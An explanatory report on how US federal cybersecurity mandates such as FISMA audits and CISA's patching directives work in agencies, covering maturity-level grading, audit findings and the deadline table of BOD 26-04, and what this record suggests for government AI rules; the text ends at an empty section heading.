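# How US federal cybersecurity mandates spread through agencies, and what their record implies for government AI

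## Who issues federal security mandates and who checks them

Each federal department and agency buys, operates and defends its own computer systems, and Congress has made the head of each agency responsible for securing them. Since 2002, Congress and the White House have tried to raise the standard across all agencies by issuing mandates, which are binding instructions to do things such as run a security program, fix certain software flaws by a deadline, or make staff log in a certain way. The central statute is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which largely replaced the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002. Both are called FISMA.

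The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes federal agencies' policies on both security and artificial intelligence. Its memoranda for 2025 and 2026 include guidance on how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22), alongside orders on software security, event logging and encryption. The same agencies must follow both sets of rules, often through the same technology officials, and the same auditors check compliance. More than twenty years of audits show how agencies handled security orders. That record is some evidence of how they will handle AI orders, though a login rule is much easier to check than most rules about AI.

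### The bodies and their instruments

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Cybersecurity*, a background paper for Congress, describes three tiers of responsibility. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives agencies strategic direction, the Department of Homeland Security provides operational support, and each agency defends its own systems.

OMB is part of the president's executive office and reviews every agency's budget. It usually sets policy requirements for all agencies through numbered memoranda. Sometimes the president first issues an executive order and OMB fills in the details. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 44* (2024), which contains FISMA, OMB's director oversees agencies' security practices, ensures that they adopt federal standards and can take action to hold them accountable.

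The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carries out Homeland Security's part. The statute still names the Secretary of Homeland Security because CISA did not exist when Congress passed the 2014 law. *Senate Report 117-274* describes a later bill meant to add CISA to the law. CISA's main instrument is the binding operational directive, a compulsory order to protect federal systems against a known or reasonably suspected threat. For an urgent and substantial threat, the Secretary can issue an emergency directive instead. Neither may conflict with federal technical standards, and OMB can revise or repeal a binding directive that departs from OMB policy. Since 2021, the Secretary has also been able to hunt for intruders and weaknesses on agency systems without giving notice. CISA cannot punish an agency that ignores it.

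Those technical standards come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. NIST keeps a catalog of controls, which are specific safeguards such as a second proof of identity at login or a regular scan for software flaws. How many controls a system needs depends on how much harm its failure would do, rated low, moderate or high on NIST's scale. The agency responsible for the system puts the controls in place, has someone assess them, and takes the results to a senior official, who decides whether to sign an authorization to operate. No system should go into use without that signature. By signing, the official accepts the risk that remains with the controls in place, but does not certify that the system is safe.

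Much federal computing now happens on machines that private companies own. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, manages FedRAMP, a program that reviews the security of cloud services so that many agencies can reuse the results. According to GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), OMB set up the program in 2011, Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and OMB told agencies in 2024 to make sure their contracts hold cloud companies to FedRAMP's requirements. The requirements need to be in the contracts because an OMB memorandum binds agencies but not the companies they hire.

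Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) check the results. Most agencies have an inspector general, independent of the managers, who must evaluate the agency's security program every year or choose an outside firm to do it. The evaluation must include tests on a representative subset of the agency's systems. GAO works for Congress and periodically reviews security across agencies, on subjects that it or Congress chooses. Inspectors general and GAO can recommend changes but can't order them.

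CISA's directives apply only to what officials call the civilian agencies. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 22-01* (2022), a briefing on its order about flaws that attackers are known to exploit, lists the exemptions: national security systems, and certain systems run by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The first category covers intelligence work, military command, weapons and classified information. A payroll or logistics system does not qualify merely because the military depends on it. The second category covers systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. For these systems, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence holds the policy powers that OMB holds elsewhere. Despite the exemptions from CISA's orders, the Defense Department's inspector general still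 audits the department under FISMA, most recently in DoW OIG's *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), whose title uses the department's newer name, the Department of War.

### One requirement, from statute to login screen

Multifactor login is a good example. It requires users to prove their identity with something besides a password, typically a smart card or a security key, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in.

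A provision of the U.S. Code requires every agency to use multifactor authentication for remote access and for each account with elevated privileges, meaning the accounts of people who administer systems. OMB then gave this requirement more prominence in a January 2022 memorandum, *M-22-09* (2022), which sets out a move to "zero trust", a design that checks every user and device wherever they connect from. OMB (2022) wanted agencies to treat every application as though it were reachable from the internet, so agencies had to rely on strong logins for protection that the office network's perimeter used to provide.

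Neither document gives an administrator much practical detail. The agency gets the technical content from NIST, whose publications cover the government's identity card, the strength of different login methods and the controls for authentication and remote access. The agency's chief information officer turns this into an internal policy, a job the agency head delegates under FISMA. The policy specifies which accounts are covered, which kind of card or key they require, the deadline and who may grant exceptions. The agency's exposure to attack changes only when an administrator switches off password-only login for a group of accounts in the settings of a sign-in service.

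The agency then counts its accounts and reports the figures to OMB and CISA. Its inspector general separately answers a fixed set of questions, which CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) lists with the evidence and standards for each. Two of the questions cover multifactor login, one for ordinary users and one for privileged users, and the inspector general rates the agency on each using a five-level maturity scale. For privileged users, an agency reaches level 2 with a plan and a risk assessment. Level 4 requires strong login for all privileged users, including those who can change the agency's internet address records. OMB considers level 4 effective security. OMB combines the agencies' figures and the inspectors general's evaluations in a yearly report, which the federal chief information officers' handbook describes under *FISMA Report to Congress*.

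A mandate can stall in several places, starting with the statute itself. An agency head may exempt a system by personally certifying to OMB, among other things, that operational needs would make the requirement excessively burdensome. Probably more often, the work stops partway without any certification. An agency may write a policy that its staff don't apply consistently, which is common enough to have its own step on the maturity scale (level 2, "Defined"). An old application may not accept smart cards, and the money to replace it may be two budgets away. *Examining Ongoing Cybersecurity Threats Within the Department of the Interior* (Greenblatt, 2023), the testimony of the department's inspector general to a House subcommittee, describes an inspection his office published that January. A year after OMB's memorandum, the inspectors still counted a lack of multifactor authentication among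 the failures that put critical systems at risk.

GAO's June 2026 report examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring, the ongoing check that controls still work, on only three. Most agencies had a monitoring plan but did not always review the security reports that the cloud companies sent them. Eight systems are too few to generalize from, as GAO cautions, but the lapses show that the required documents can exist at every step without anyone having read them.

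### Four stages that are easy to confuse

Officials and reporters often say that an agency has "implemented" a mandate. This can mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is different.

- Order issued: a body with the authority to do so has published a binding instruction.
- Compliance reported: the agency has told OMB, CISA or Congress that it has done what the order requires.
- Compliance verified: someone other than the managers responsible has examined evidence, such as settings, scans or records, and confirmed it.
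- Security gained: attackers succeed less often, or do less damage, than they would have without the order.

Suppose an agency correctly reports that 95% of its 10,000 user accounts use multifactor login. The other 500 accounts include those of all 40 administrators, who still use passwords because their everyday tools do not work with the smart card. An auditor checks 50 accounts at random and finds two or three without multifactor login, about as many as expected at 95% coverage. There is roughly an 82% chance that the sample includes no administrators. The auditor therefore confirms the report, even though an intruder who steals one administrator's password can create accounts, read other people's files and switch off the logs.

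In this invented case, 9,500 people became harder to impersonate, but the agency gained very little protection against an attacker who goes after the accounts that matter most. The problem was that all accounts were counted as equal, not that anyone lied or that verification didn't work as designed. Inspectors ask separately about privileged users to catch this kind of gap, and they would catch this one, provided that the agency knows which of its accounts are privileged.

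Audits also judge compliance and effectiveness separately. In an audit published by FHFA OIG (2026), the inspector general's office for the federal housing finance regulator, the firm Sikich concluded that the agency had complied with FISMA but that its security program was not effective, at level 2 overall. FISMA requires an agency to have a program with certain parts, and an agency can have all of them without their working well. GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) reports that inspectors general rated the programs of 15 of 23 civilian agencies ineffective for 2022.

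Even an "effective" rating does not establish the fourth stage, a gain in security. NIST calls a control effective when the agency has implemented it correctly, it operates as intended, and it produces the desired outcome in meeting the system's security requirements. The rating measures the control against the requirement, so a control can meet all three criteria and still stop few attacks if the required safeguard was the wrong one. Showing a gain in security requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which is much harder than an audit and done much less often.

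### Five questions to ask of any mandate

Mandates vary widely in design, mainly in how specific the task is, whether outsiders can see if the agency did it, who verifies it, what happens if the agency fails to comply, and who pays.

FISMA is much less specific than CISA's directives. It has agencies provide protection "commensurate with the risk", which leaves nearly everything to judgment. A 2019 directive that CISA summarizes in its briefing gives agencies 15 days to fix a critical flaw on an internet-facing system and 30 days for a flaw one grade lower. Two people looking at the same server would agree on whether the agency had met those deadlines, but they might disagree about whether its protection matched the risk. However, an agency can follow a specific order to the letter and still leave a danger that nobody listed unaddressed.

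The public record often gives only grades and totals, because a detailed list of an agency's weaknesses could also help attackers. FISMA requires evaluators to protect such information, so the Justice Department's inspector general released only a commentary and summary of an audit of the FBI's security program by the accounting firm KPMG (DOJ OIG, 2026). GAO withheld the names of the eight cloud systems it examined.

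Compliance can be checked by inspectors general in yearly tests, by GAO in occasional reviews, or by automated monitoring tools. Under CISA's order on exploited flaws, agencies first filed status reports through an online form. From October 2022, reporting moved to a federal dashboard that receives data from monitoring tools on agency networks. Such tools can continuously check every device they can reach, but they miss any device that nobody connected to them. Auditors see less of the network but can ask why a setting is the way it is.

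An agency that misses a requirement usually receives a recommendation. FISMA sets no fine for agencies that fall short. GAO's cloud review ended with 12 recommendations to three agencies. Veterans Affairs agreed with its recommendations, the State Department neither agreed nor disagreed, and the Small Business Administration sent no comments. Congress can call officials to a hearing, and OMB can use its control over budgets, but each has to decide that the matter is worth the effort. Unlike an agency, a company that falls short can lose a contract.

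The body that writes an order often does not pay for it. Executive Order 14028 of 2021, the source of much of the current push on federal security, applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase meaning that an agency had to find the funds in its own budget or ask Congress for more. FISMA requires each agency to state in its yearly performance plan the time, staff and money its security program needs. Homeland Security may supply monitoring tools to an agency that asks for them, either free or for a charge. An agency that gets an order without money has to take the funds from other work, and the main expense is usually an old system that cannot support the new login.

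## FISMA and its yearly grades

In practice, the security program that FISMA requires is a cycle of steps that an agency repeats for each of its systems. The inspector general grades the program as a whole each year.

### One system through the cycle

An agency that runs a system for paying research grants to universities first enters it in an inventory, which should also list cloud services, public websites and anything a contractor operates for the agency. These lists are often incomplete, and staff can't patch or monitor a system they don't know about. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) covers networked devices such as building controls and laboratory equipment, which OMB told agencies to inventory by September 2024. Two years after that deadline, 15 of 22 civilian agencies had an inventory, 11 were maintaining it, and seven had met all of OMB's requirements.

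The agency then uses NIST's standard to rate the system's impact, meaning how much harm would follow if outsiders read the data, if someone altered it, or if the system stopped working. Each of the three gets its own rating. Limited harm is low, serious harm is moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm is high. The system's overall rating is the highest of the three. The grants system might be low for secrecy, because most awards are public, and low for downtime, because a university can wait a few days for its money. Tampering is more serious, because a thief who changed a bank account number could collect the payments. If the agency rates that harm as moderate, the whole system is moderate-impact.

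The rating determines which set of NIST controls the agency starts from. Staff adjust the set to fit the system and record the result in a system security plan, which shows whether each control is in place, planned or inherited. A system inherits a control when someone else provides it, such as the locks on a data center's doors. Agencies also inherit controls from cloud companies whose security the government has reviewed.

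Keeping these plans current can take years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspector general's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) follows one change to NIST's catalog. In 2020, NIST added a family of controls for risks from outside vendors. OMB gives agencies a year to adopt such changes, but the EPA's chief information officer did not order their adoption until November 2023. The vendor of the EPA's compliance software had added the new controls by March 2025, but in July the EPA still hadn't updated all of its security plans. As a result, it could not yet track or assess the controls across its systems.

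Once the controls are in place, an assessor checks them by reading records, interviewing staff and running tests. The EPA requires this every year and after any significant change to a system. A senior official then uses the results to decide whether to sign the authorization to operate. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024), which counted 15 ineffective programs among 23 civilian agencies, also covers authorizations. For fiscal 2022, the 23 agencies reported 6,218 systems. Officials had authorized 5,959 of them, or about 96%, and the other 259 were operating without authorization. Eleven agencies had authorized every system, while one had authorized only 54%.

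After the signature, staff keep monitoring the system, increasingly with tools that Homeland Security supplies. When they find a weakness they can't fix right away, they enter it in a "plan of action and milestones", a log with a target date for each weakness. The official can see from the log what risk remains, but the log also allows an agency to follow the process correctly while a known weakness stays open.

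### How inspectors general grade a program

For fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), inspectors general answered 25 questions about their agencies. They answer 20 of these, the core metrics, every year. The other five, the supplemental metrics, change from year to year. The questions cover ten domains, such as security training and incident response, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Inspectors general answer each question by choosing one of five maturity levels. The table applies the levels to patching, the routine work of fixing software flaws.

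| Level | Name | What it could look like for patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | Staff patch when somebody notices a problem |
| 2 | Defined | The agency has a written policy, but some offices don't follow it |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | Every office follows the policy, but nobody measures how well it works |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | The agency tracks how long fixes take and changes its process when they take too long |
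| 5 | Optimized | Patching is routine everywhere, and the agency regularly adapts it to new threats |

OMB sets the threshold for effective security at level 4, in guidance that CISA publishes. This is the first level at which an agency collects evidence on whether its procedures work. A level 3 agency may be well defended, but it can't show this with its own data.

The method for turning answers into a grade changed in fiscal 2023. The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), by CIGIE, the inspectors general's joint council, describes both methods. Inspectors general used to give a domain whichever level came up most often, so a domain with three answers at level 2 and four at level 4 got a 4. They now take an average, which for the same domain is about 3.1. They average the core answers for each function, then average the functions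 to get an overall score, which they don't automatically round. The supplemental answers have a separate average, which inspectors general weigh with other evidence, such as the results of simulated attacks and the agency's progress on earlier recommendations.

An average can still hide a serious failure. For example, an agency could score 5 on both incident response questions, 1 on both configuration management questions (secure settings and patching), and 4 on every other core question.

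| Function | Core questions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 1 | 4.00 |
| Identify | 5 | 4.00 |
| Protect | 8 | 3.25 |
| Detect | 2 | 4.00 |
| Respond | 2 | 5.00 |
| Recover | 2 | 4.00 |
| Overall (average of the six functions) | 20 | 4.04 |

The agency's overall score is above 4, although it has no formal process for patching its computers or setting them up securely. This is partly because each function makes up a sixth of the score, even though protect has eight core questions and govern has one. If all 20 questions counted equally, the agency would get 3.8. In fiscal 2025, OMB and CIGIE tested a different weighting in the background, which gave double weight to questions about governance, inventories and other basics that later steps depend on, but no extra weight to patching.

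The inspector general in this example would know about the failure, would have to comment on every answer below level 4, and could call the program ineffective despite the average. There is some evidence that inspectors general pay special attention to safeguards like these. In CIGIE's statistical analysis of fiscal 2020 to 2022, an agency was about 3.3 times more likely to be rated effective if its protect function was one level higher.

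The same discretion makes the grades hard to compare. In CISA's sample scores, the inspector general accepts an average of 3.6 as effective for the identify function but rejects 3.4 for the recover function. In an example from CIGIE, a program with a core average of 3.4 can pass because its supplemental average is higher and the agency has been fixing old weaknesses. Real grades vary in the same way. The EPA scored 3 in every function in 2021 and 2022, and its inspector general rated the program effective both times. The Interior Department averaged 3.4 in 2022 and failed. The U.S. Agency for International Development passed that year with a 2 for identify, the function that includes knowing what systems an agency has.

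Such differences can be justified. A small agency with simple systems may decide that level 4 isn't worth the cost, while an intelligence agency may need level 5. But GAO concluded in 2022 that the ratings were too inconsistent to compare easily across government, and asked OMB for a more precise scale than "effective" or "not effective". OMB's director rejected the idea in December 2023, arguing that the existing scale already gave enough context.

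### The government-wide record

The large civilian agencies have mostly failed their yearly FISMA evaluations. GAO counted seven effective programs among the 23 agencies in fiscal 2020, five in 2021 and eight in 2022. The number never exceeded eight from 2017 to 2022.

CIGIE's figures go one year further and include small agencies. The share of all agencies with an effective program was about 60% throughout fiscal 2020 to 2023. Among the 24 largest, which include the Defense Department, the number was about 4% higher in 2023 than in 2020, a difference of at most one agency. The 60% figure is much higher than GAO's because small agencies outnumber large ones and do better. In 2022, about 50 of 84 agencies had effective programs, and at most nine of those were large (GAO's eight, plus possibly Defense). So about seven in ten small agencies had effective programs, compared with about one in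 three large ones.

CIGIE suggests that large departments have more trouble applying a program across their many divisions. Some officials told GAO that audits of small agencies are more thorough, because an auditor with limited time can test only a little of each division in a large department. If so, the actual gap between small and large agencies may be wider than the gap in their grades.

Audits for fiscal 2025 continue the pattern. HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance* (2026) reports that an audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young found the department's program ineffective for the sixth year in a row. The department did not reach level 4 in any of the six functions. It was at level 3 on the core metrics but only level 1 on the supplemental ones, which for 2025 mostly covered governance. The auditors made ten recommendations, and the department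 rejected three.

FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten domains. The exception was incident response, where it reached level 5. Agencies commonly do best in this area, and CIGIE found that "respond" had the highest average of any function across all agencies, at 3.49. Agencies were better at handling attacks they knew about than at the daily work of tracking their systems and configuring them securely.

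The EPA did much better, with 19 of 25 answers at level 4 and an overall rating of level 4. But its auditors also tested the agency's filtering tool by sending four emails with made-up personal and financial data from an EPA account to an outside address. The tool blocked only one, in which the fake numbers were as obvious as a row of 1s. Some of the same data got through when the auditors put it in an attachment. The tool's vendor said it looks for words such as "SSN" or "credit card" near a number, and a real leak might not include them. EPA OIG also found that the agency did not regularly check whether the tool worked, but still rated that part of the program level 4. The test was tiny, but it found a problem that the questionnaire alone might well have missed.

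### Findings that come back

Many of the weaknesses are old. According to ExecutiveGov, only two of the auditors' 19 recommendations to Veterans Affairs were new. The auditors closed six earlier recommendations because the department had resolved the issues, but the department didn't agree with the remaining recommendations.

The Internal Revenue Service has a similar problem with patching. Its fiscal 2026 audit found critical flaws that staff had not fixed within the required 30 days on six of the seven systems sampled (O'Bannon, 2026, *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report*). The inspector general for tax administration credited the IRS with improvements in some areas but still rated the program "not effective" (Bracken, 2026, *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*).

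Across government, eight of the ten lowest-scoring core metrics were the same in 2021, 2022 and 2023. They included patching, secure settings, control of administrators' accounts and tests of recovery plans. There are only 20 core metrics, so some would repeat in the bottom ten even if every score were rising. The lowest score is more informative. In all three years it was for the security of outside suppliers, the only core metric on which agencies averaged just level 2.

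GAO asked the inspectors general of 24 agencies why security programs were ineffective. Twenty-one pointed to a lack of management accountability, 19 to a shortage of resources (usually money for technology), and 14 to trouble hiring and keeping skilled staff. Most called these factors "somewhat" important rather than "significant", so no single cause stands out. But a security team can fix few of these problems without help from the agency's leaders.

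Some agencies fixed what auditors found. The EPA completed the work its inspector general recommended in the fiscal 2023 audit, including better logging and an automated way to detect unauthorized devices. In its 2025 audit, six answers were below level 4, and three of those reflected weaknesses from the year before, which the agency was already correcting.

### Why OMB's own ratings looked better

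OMB used to publish a much more favorable scorecard. PubKGroup's *Government’s Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board* reports that OMB rated 72 agencies as "managing risk" in one annual assessment, up from 62 in fiscal 2018 and 33 in 2017. Inspectors general rated at most eight of the 23 large civilian agencies effective in any of those years.

Both sets of ratings could be accurate, because they measured different things. OMB's scorecard covered small agencies as well as large ones and relied heavily on self-reported figures. Chief information officers report these figures in a separate questionnaire, most recently CISA's *FY25 FISMA CIO Metrics v1.1* (2025), which covers hundreds of numbers, such as how many systems use encryption. An agency can do well on these by installing a safeguard on most of its systems. To get a level 4 from the inspector general, it must also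 apply its procedures consistently, measure how well they work and use the results.

Self-reported totals can also be correct but misleading. One agency gave GAO the example of an organization with ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their stored data, and the tenth consists of 100,000 devices that store sensitive data without encryption. The organization can truthfully report that 90% of its systems encrypt stored data, although less than 0.01% of its machines do.

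OMB's rating was therefore a reasonable measure of whether agencies were deploying the tools the White House wanted, but much weaker evidence that their programs worked. A member of Congress who saw only the rise from 33 to 72 could easily have confused the two.

### Does FISMA reward paperwork?

Critics of FISMA have long argued that it makes agencies good at producing documents but does little for their security. Many officials who work with its metrics partly agree. In GAO's survey, 12 of 24 chief information officers' offices and 10 of 23 inspectors general said the metrics do not always accurately show whether a program is effective. Fifteen of the 24 offices and nine of 24 inspectors general wanted more emphasis on risk and less on compliance.

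The inspectors general's answers are stronger evidence than those of the chief information officers, who have an interest in faulting a test that most of their agencies fail. Some of the inspectors general's staff told GAO that audits should reflect how well an agency handles real security problems, and that in large departments auditors ask the same divisions for the same documents every year.

The figures that agencies report also support the critics. In fiscal 2022, officials had authorized 95% of systems, but only 5% (318 of 6,218) had gone through an exercise in which a friendly team imitates an attacker. Ten of the 23 agencies had no such team. The metrics covered this testing, but 15 chief information officers' offices complained that the metrics set no target for it. Authorization is more than paperwork because it depends on an assessment, and simulated attacks on every minor system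 would waste money, but agencies were still far more thorough about authorizing systems than about testing them with simulated attacks.

OMB has defended the metrics by arguing that different questions for large and small agencies would make results harder to compare, and that large changes every year would make it impossible to measure progress. GAO recommended in 2024 that OMB tie the metrics to performance goals and to the causes of failure, such as weak management accountability. GAO still listed both recommendations as open in February 2025.

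### Whether the reforms improved the grades

Defenders of FISMA can point out that the evaluations have changed substantially. Before 2015, inspectors general mostly answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agency had trained its staff in security. The 2014 law required them to judge effectiveness too, and by 2017 the five maturity levels covered every domain. In 2022, OMB cut the list from 57 questions to the 20 core metrics, and it has encouraged evaluators to move from a yearly check toward continuous assessment. The fiscal 2025 guidance directs inspectors general to focus on the practical effects of weak controls, not just on whether controls exist.

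The grades give this argument limited support. CIGIE found that average scores rose on 18 of the 20 core metrics between 2021 and 2023, with the largest gains in supply chain security and risk management. The number of large civilian agencies with effective programs also rose from five to eight in 2022. But the questions changed that year, and CIGIE attributes shifts in the ratings partly to the shorter list. Small agencies' ratings fell by 9% that year. If agencies had simply become more secure, ratings for the two groups would probably not have moved in opposite directions.

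The share of all agencies with effective programs stayed at about 60%, even as scores on individual metrics improved. But the core metric covering ongoing assessment and system authorizations slipped by 0.1% between 2021 and 2023 and dropped into the bottom ten. The score for detecting and analyzing incidents fell by 6%.

Flat grades may mean that agencies made no progress under the reforms, or that they improved just enough to keep the same grade on harder questions. The record can't show which, because OMB changed the questions and the scoring within two years of each other. The reforms probably made the evaluations more informative, since "level 2 in patching" is more specific than "yes, the agency has a patching program", but there is much less evidence that they improved the programs themselves.

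The cycle also depends on OMB issuing its instructions on time. In September 2026, the last month of the fiscal year, GAO found that OMB had not issued updated guidance for fiscal 2026. Agencies that had not finished their device inventories had no new deadline for doing so.

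## Orders to patch listed flaws by a deadline

CISA's patching orders leave agencies much less discretion than FISMA does. CISA names the flaw, sets a deadline for every civilian agency to fix it, and collects data on whether each agency did.

Three binding operational directives (BODs) have set deadlines for agencies to patch flaws. BOD 19-02, from 2019, gave agencies 15 or 30 days to fix serious flaws that CISA's scans found on internet-facing systems. BOD 22-01, from November 2021, set deadlines for flaws that attackers had already used. On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced both with BOD 26-04, whose deadlines run from three days to whenever the agency next upgrades the machine.

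### How a flaw gets onto the list

Each publicly known flaw has an identifier, called a CVE number, and most have a severity score, which does not reflect whether anyone has used the flaw in a real attack. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, attackers have used less than 4% of known flaws. Many "critical" flaws are so complex that they have only been exploited in a laboratory. In some very damaging attacks, attackers combined several flaws with lower scores, using one to get into a network and others to gain more control.

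When attackers exploit a flaw, they tend to start quickly. By CISA's figures, they used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. CISA therefore wanted agencies to shift time from the thousands of flaws that might never be exploited to the few that already had been.

CISA created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog for this purpose. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. The evidence comes from security companies, other governments, CISA's own investigations of break-ins, and daily searches of public reports. If CISA's analysts doubt a report, they leave the flaw out and wait for better evidence. Once they have it, they aim to add the flaw within 24 hours.

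The catalog opened with about 290 flaws, while the national database held more than 160,000. If attackers had used even 2% of those, the catalog would have needed more than 3,200 entries, so it was probably far from complete. But it was short enough for an agency to work through.

Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw if its CVE number dated from 2021 or later, and six months if it was older. CISA could change these periods when the risk was grave. An agency that could not install a fix in time had to take the machine off its network or isolate it. CISA granted no waivers, but it asked agencies with difficult cases to contact it with an estimated completion date. From October 2022, agencies not yet connected to the federal dashboard had to file an update every two weeks. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that no agency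 faced a penalty for missing a deadline.

Two weeks is slow compared with attackers, who had used half of the exploited flaws within two days, according to CISA's own figures. The deadline could still help, because the first attacks on a flaw rarely reach every organization that has it. But an agency could meet the deadline and still have an intruder who got in during the first week, and BOD 22-01 did not require anyone to check for intruders.

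### Whether agencies patched faster

CISA published its main figures in September 2023, when the catalog passed 1,000 entries. It reported that civilian agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. It also reported a 72% drop in the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more.

These figures show that agencies gave listed flaws priority, but not how much of that was due to the order. Flaws that attackers are using also get urgent warnings from vendors and a lot of press coverage, so agencies would probably have fixed many of them quickly anyway. CISA was also judging its own program with data that only it could see in full.

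In 2024, Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security by scanning them from outside, found that federal civilian agencies were about one and a half times as likely as other organizations to fix a listed flaw by CISA's deadline. Anyone can read the catalog but only the agencies have to follow it, so the gap is some evidence that the order mattered. However, CISA also scans the agencies' systems and helps supply their monitoring tools, which may explain part of the gap. Bitsight's scans also miss anything that isn't visible from the internet.

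Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which CISA officials cited when they announced the new directive, is less encouraging. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. Verizon's figures cover organizations generally, most of which don't have to meet CISA's deadlines, so they don't show that federal agencies slowed down. They do suggest that publishing a list is not enough to get flaws fixed. None of these figures show whether faster patching led to fewer break-ins.

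### Four facts that now set the deadline

BOD 22-01 treated every recent flaw on the list alike, whether it was on a public website or on a computer in a locked laboratory. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four facts:

- Public exposure: whether a stranger can reach the machine over the internet or another public network.
- KEV listing: whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog.
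- Automation: whether an attacker can reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to breaking in.
- Control gained: whether the attacker gets total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or only partial control.

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for each flaw. The agency has to answer the first for each of its machines, because the same flaw can be on both a public web server and an internal one.

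The four facts can combine in 16 ways. CERT/CC, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists all 16 in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people applying the directive. The table below rearranges them.

| Flaw and machine | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
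| Listed, public | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |
| Listed, internal | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Unlisted, public | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Unlisted, internal | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

The "check" is what CISA calls forensic triage, a quick investigation of whether someone has already broken into the machine. "Next upgrade" means the agency can wait until it next rebuilds the machine or gives it a scheduled major upgrade.

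In the table, an agency has three days to patch a flaw when at least three of the four facts point to danger. Agencies never have more than 14 days to patch a listed flaw, even if nothing else about it is alarming.

Some published summaries misstate the deadlines. Agencies have 14 days to fix a listed flaw that offers total control if the machine is internal and the attack can't be automated. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells scanning software, gives them three days for any listed flaw that offers total control, so an agency that followed it would rush some work unnecessarily. CIQ's *Three days to remediate*, a blog post from a Linux company, wrongly reserves the three-day deadline for flaws that meet all four criteria, which would cause an agency that followed it to miss deadlines.

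### Two flaws worked through the table

On October 21, 2026, CISA urged organizations to immediately patch two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites. gHale (2026) reported in *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* that the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, though CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit them. We assume that the attack can be automated and gives total control, which is likely for flaws of this kind.

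Before CISA added both flaws to its catalog on October 26, the table would have given an agency three days to fix a public web server and 60 days to fix an internal one. Once they were listed, it would have given three days for either server and also required the agency to check for a break-in. Under BOD 22-01, the default deadline for both servers would have been two weeks after listing, with no deadline before then.

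The other example is a 2015 flaw in libuser, a Linux component that manages user accounts. CISA listed it in August 2026. An attacker must first get onto the machine some other way, as compliancehub.wiki explains, so probably can't automate the whole attack. Before the listing, an agency could have left the flaw on an internal machine until the next upgrade, but now the agency has 14 days to fix it.

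On a public server, the deadline depends on how much control the attacker gains. The agency still has 14 days if that control is partial, but if it is total, the agency has three days and must also check for a break-in. CISA gave agencies two weeks to fix this flaw. The old directive would have allowed six months because the flaw's CVE number predates 2021.

Agencies can sometimes lengthen a deadline by changing one of the four facts. If the agency had taken the public PHP server off the internet before the flaws were listed, the deadline would have been 60 days instead of three. Doing so after the listing would not have changed the deadline, because the table then gives three days for those flaws on both public and internal machines.

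### Why CISA changed the rules

CISA's main argument in the directive was that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Chris Butera, the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, put it more strongly, telling reporters that "defenders cannot afford to take weeks" to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in bulk (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, Reuters).

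CISA also said the directive reflects priorities in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump had signed the week before. The order gave the directive political backing, but the three-day deadline probably didn't come from it, since Reuters had reported in May that officials were already considering one.

CISA also argued that agencies could find the time by putting off less important work. When it tested the new rules on data from one large agency, only 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities fell into the three-day category, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. If other agencies are similar, their staff will have far fewer urgent fixes than if they treated every serious flaw alike.

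However, these figures come from a single agency and don't show how often its staff would face an emergency. Tenable describes the 1% as a share of vulnerability "instances", which usually means one flaw on 1,000 laptops counts 1,000 times. If an agency had 100,000 instances, and the urgent 1% consisted of 50 different flaws on about 20 public servers each, its staff would have to respond to 50 separate three-day deadlines, even though the other 99% of instances could wait longer.

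### Whether agencies can meet a three-day deadline

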